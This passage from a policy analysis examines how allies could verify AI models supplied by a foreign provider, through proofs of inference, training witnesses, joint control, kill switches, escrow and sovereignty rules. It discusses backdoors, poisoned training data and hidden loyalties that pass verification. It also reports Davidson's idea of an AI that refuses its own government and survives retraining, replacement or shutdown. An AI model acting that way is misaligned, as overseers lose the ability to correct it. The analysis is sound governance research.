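Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per weight and token, though part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* does not yet hide the provider's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that *FlashProve*, which does hide them, still takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast ordinary system takes to read the same text.

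If a government sends ten million requests a day and gets 500-token answers, proving every answer at 0.4 seconds a token would take about 23,000 chips running around the clock, and many more for a frontier model. If the government instead demands proofs only for one in a thousand answers, picked at random after it receives them, about 23 chips are enough. A provider that used a cheaper model for 1 percent of requests would still face about a hundred demands a day for proofs it couldn't supply. This works only if the provider fixes its model and its source of randomness in advance, so that it can reproduce any honest answer later.

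Other systems save money by checking only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a run with a 70-billion-weight model. Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but their guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the promised model, so it might miss a mildly compressed copy. Their current version also reveals some information about the model.

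Song's system runs alongside a normal commercial service and lets the provider commit to the number format, hidden instructions and reasoning settings as well as the weights. Changing those settings is among the easiest ways to reduce quality unnoticed. By default, a provider could fake just under half of the work and still pass. A provider that faked half would survive each random check half the time. The system makes 105 such checks in each of three groups, enough to defeat a provider that secretly prepares 2⁶⁴ versions and submits the luckiest one. Lowering the tolerated share of faked work to a tenth requires 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. Song has tested complete proofs only on small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

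A valid proof can also give a false impression of quality. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that when the weights stay private, a proof does not establish that the model is as large as the provider declares. A recipient should therefore combine proofs with its own tests of what the model can do.

Like attestation, a proof of this kind cannot show that the shared system is independent. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes verification of training and poisoning of training data from what its system proves. The proof shows only that the provider ran the agreed computation, which would include any backdoor already in the model.

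A recipient that holds the weights but rents someone else's computers can check the system much more easily, by rerunning a few answers on its own machine and comparing the results. *DiFR* detected severe compression almost perfectly this way from just 300 tokens of output.

### Witnessing the training

To find out whether a model is clean, a partner must examine how the provider made it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose keeping a signed record of the whole training run. Training consists of many small updates to the weights, and for each one the record contains a fingerprint of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The weights at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert or remove an update later. The system also repeats some randomly chosen updates and checks that the results match.

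On a model with 2 billion weights, the record slowed training by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make scientific papers more trustworthy, and tested it only on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system also relies on a protected program on the trainer's own computer, which they assume the trainer can't forge. That assumption is reasonable for a university laboratory but much less so for an intelligence agency.

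Repeating a random sample of training updates detects widespread cheating more reliably than it detects a few false updates. If the system repeats 1 percent of updates, a provider that falsified 300 would escape detection about 5 percent of the time, but one that falsified five would escape 95 percent of the time. In the experiments described earlier, a simple backdoor took fewer than a thousand training examples, which could fit into a handful of updates. Repeating half of all updates would catch at least one of five false ones 97 percent of the time, but would take much more computation.

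Joint training could close one gap that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found, in which a dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The two governments could generate these numbers together. Each would choose a secret number, publish its fingerprint, then reveal the number, and they would combine the two. As long as one side chose honestly, neither could control the result.

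The partner would still have to judge the data, because even a perfect record shows only which examples the provider used. Harmful examples can look harmless, as Anthropic's experiment with automated screening showed. Liu and Sharma designed the record to hide the training method from whoever checks it, but the partner would have to see the data to judge it, and the provider may want to keep the data secret too.

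Cryptography can't yet replace the witnesses. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light retraining takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this delay by instead proving that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples an auditor chooses. The score is useful evidence of quality but reveals little about hidden behaviour.

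Another approach is to repeat part of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method could take one to six years to develop, and warned that it may be impossible to show that a given training record is the only one that could have produced the weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes special chips that could confirm that a training run followed agreed rules without revealing its details. Even then, a provider could train a better model on ordinary chips at a secret site.

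### Splitting control among allies

Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", would give partners partial control of the model. It is named after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay companies to build the most advanced models and agree to stop training such models outside the project.

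The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Such decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and which limits to place on its behaviour, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country. America's allies could therefore block a major decision, but they couldn't force the United States to share anything.

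The project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key. At least six would have to agree before anyone could use the model. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. These measures are meant to stop Washington from seizing the system once it becomes powerful.

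This is one of the few proposals that addresses all three tests for the founders. They would know which models exist, because they would jointly own the only project allowed to train them. They would also have machines on their own soil and a say in how the model behaves. The promise to outsiders is much weaker, because outsiders would get only restricted access to whatever the members decide to release.

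Theft is the obvious danger. Forethought acknowledges that adding more countries could make the project harder to secure. A thief would need six parts to unlock a stored copy, which is better protection than a single key. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so every site that runs it is a target. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Belfield nonetheless supports a joint American-led project, partly because it could concentrate training at well-guarded sites.

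The nine governments could misuse any model they can use, and the plan relies on their agreement to restrain them. A host country could also try to disable the shutdown switches before seizing the machines on its territory. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

The original Intelsat is evidence that a leading power will sometimes share control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States invited allies into the system in 1964, although it had the money and technology to build one alone. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed some allied support, and members got free access to inventions and technical data. Washington also promised to renegotiate later, expecting less favourable terms, and kept that promise. The final agreements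 took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and moved management away from the American company that had run the system.

The United States had particular reasons to be generous with its civilian satellite system. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. Sharing the system also gave away little military power, because military communications ran on separate satellites. A leading state would give away far more by sharing its best AI, and may not need anything comparable from its partners.

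### Using allied leverage before it fades

Tom Davidson (2026), in a post for Forethought's newsletter, suggests ways for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to secure access without building their own frontier models. They could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, as Leicht also proposes, or invest very large sums in the companies on similar terms. Davidson thinks they should insist on the same commercial terms as American businesses and on comparable access for their armed forces.

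Equal terms would help protect the quality of a partner's service, because a provider would find it harder to weaken that service without affecting its customers at home. Attestation could show that a ministry in London was using the same model as a bank in New York. But equal commercial terms don't cover models that the provider keeps off the market.

A domestic data centre secures continued access only if the host government could run it without the American company, which would have to obey an order like the one in June. The host government would need its own trained operators, the keys to the weights and a legal right to take over. Investment in the company has a similar limit, since the company can promise its shareholders access but can't stop the US government from forbidding it. Both arrangements still give the company a reason to lobby against such an order.

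Davidson argues that partners also need a believable threat. If Washington denied them access, they could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson concedes that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Also, only countries with a role in the chip supply chain could make this threat.

The most drastic proposal would give allies kill switches on data centres in the United States, which they could use to destroy the centres if the United States later withdrew access. The proposal is meant for a time when the United States might be strong enough to ignore lost trade or goodwill, because it would directly threaten the source of that strength.

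The switches would be very dangerous. A hacker or a mistaken official could trigger one, and the United States might treat deliberate use as an act of war. Using a switch would also destroy computers that the allies' own hospitals and businesses relied on. If nine governments each had a switch with a 1 percent chance per year of going off wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be almost 9 percent per year. Requiring two governments to act together would reduce the risk to well under 1 percent if the errors were independent, but a country that had lost access would then need an ally willing to join it.

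A switch that paused a data centre for a few days would be less dangerous than one that destroyed it, and a threat to use it would be more credible, but it would also be a weaker deterrent. Either kind would require the provider to accept the sort of vulnerability that Bronk thought would discourage the Americans from building a switch into the F-35. Allies could demand a switch only while they still had considerable leverage, and Davidson warns that they will have less the longer they wait.

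### Deposits that the provider can lose

In an escrow arrangement, the provider gives something valuable to an independent third party, which returns it only if the provider keeps its word. Patell and Guest examine this as a way for the United States to reassure its adversaries, but it could also support a promise to a partner.

An escrow deposit might not hold a provider to its pledge, partly because it is unclear when the provider should get the deposit back. If it knows the date, it can keep its promise until then and break it the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would never have to end, because the United States would benefit from the chips throughout.

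The power shift problem also makes it hard to set the size of the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the provider's economy grows. A very powerful provider might also take its property back by force, although the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw a breach.

The earlier example of a provider's choices shows how much depends on whether the partner can see the breach. Suppose the provider signed when its lead was modest, has already received the partner's concession, and now has a commanding lead. Full delivery leaves it with −30. If it openly refuses, it loses 50 in trade and goodwill, which cancels out the concession, and it also loses the deposit. A deposit of just over 30 therefore makes full delivery better than openly refusing.

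Quiet cheating is much harder to deter. If the partner has only a 20 percent chance of discovering a hollow delivery, the deposit has to exceed 350. With an 80 percent chance, it has to be just over 50. Penalties alone are therefore best suited to protecting continuity, because everyone can see a cut-off. Attestation or proofs of inference could make the deposit needed to protect quality affordable too. Neither would do much to protect independence, since the partner would still be unlikely to find a hidden loyalty.

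Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and are not sure that it should. A modest version seems more realistic. Microsoft's Swiss repository already resembles an escrow that gives the partner something useful if service stops. A provider could similarly store encrypted model weights, so that a partner that lost service would receive the system itself. The repository would then become an attractive target for thieves, and the partner would need enough chips to run the model.

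### Rules inside the model

A provider could also train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest adding a commitment to sovereignty to American companies' model specifications, the published documents that describe how their models should behave. The government could support the commitment with rules about who may use a version without it, audits whenever anyone removes it, and a public process for changing it.

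A provider that pledges to share a model could state in the model's specification that the model will give the recipient's officials the same honest help as the provider's own. The recipient would then at least have a standard to hold the provider to. If swapping the countries in a question revealed a consistent bias, the provider could not claim that it had never promised neutrality.

But a published rule doesn't prove that the model follows it. A provider that wanted a secret loyalty could publish a good specification and train in an exception. Patell and Guest point out that even developers acting in good faith can't yet reliably make models refuse certain requests. The partner would also have to know that the provider had no other powerful model without the rule, and that its current models wouldn't help to build one.

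Davidson goes further and wants superintelligent AI that would refuse to help the United States crush other countries. To be binding, the refusal would have to survive American attempts to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the data centres it runs on. Davidson admits that this might seem insane to the United States, because it would permanently hand military and political power to AI. Checking the promise would also be more like predicting who would win a civil war than testing software. Patell and Guest add that a method for permanently locking in an AI's values could just as easily lock in bad ones. A modest rule that the provider can change is safer for everyone, but it gives the partner less protection.

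### How the proposals compare

In the table, "partly" means that a proposal improves the partner's position but leaves the provider an important way around it.

| Proposal | Quality | Continuity | Independence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Yes, if the partner can check delivery | Partly, through notice and remedies | No | A later government can break it |
| Fingerprint and attestation | Partly, by confirming the agreed model | No | Only against later changes | The chip maker may answer to the provider |
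| Proofs of inference | Partly, by confirming the agreed model | No | Only against later changes | Full proofs are still expensive |
| Witnessed or joint training | Partly | No | Partly | The partner has to see the data, and harmful data can look innocent |
| Intelsat for AGI, for founders | Yes | Yes | Partly | More sites to rob, and the leader may not join |
| Equal commercial terms | Partly | No | No | They don't cover models kept off the market |
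| Domestic data centres | No | Partly | No | The operator may have to obey the provider's government |
| Investment in return for access | Partly | Partly | No | The government can overrule the company |
| Allied kill switches | No | Partly, as a threat | No | Accidents, sabotage and war |
| Chips or money in escrow | Only if the partner can detect weakening | Partly | Very little | A dominant provider may ignore the loss |
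| Weights in escrow | No | Yes, with enough chips | No | Theft and misuse |
| Sovereignty rules in the model | No | No | Partly | The provider can train in a secret exception |
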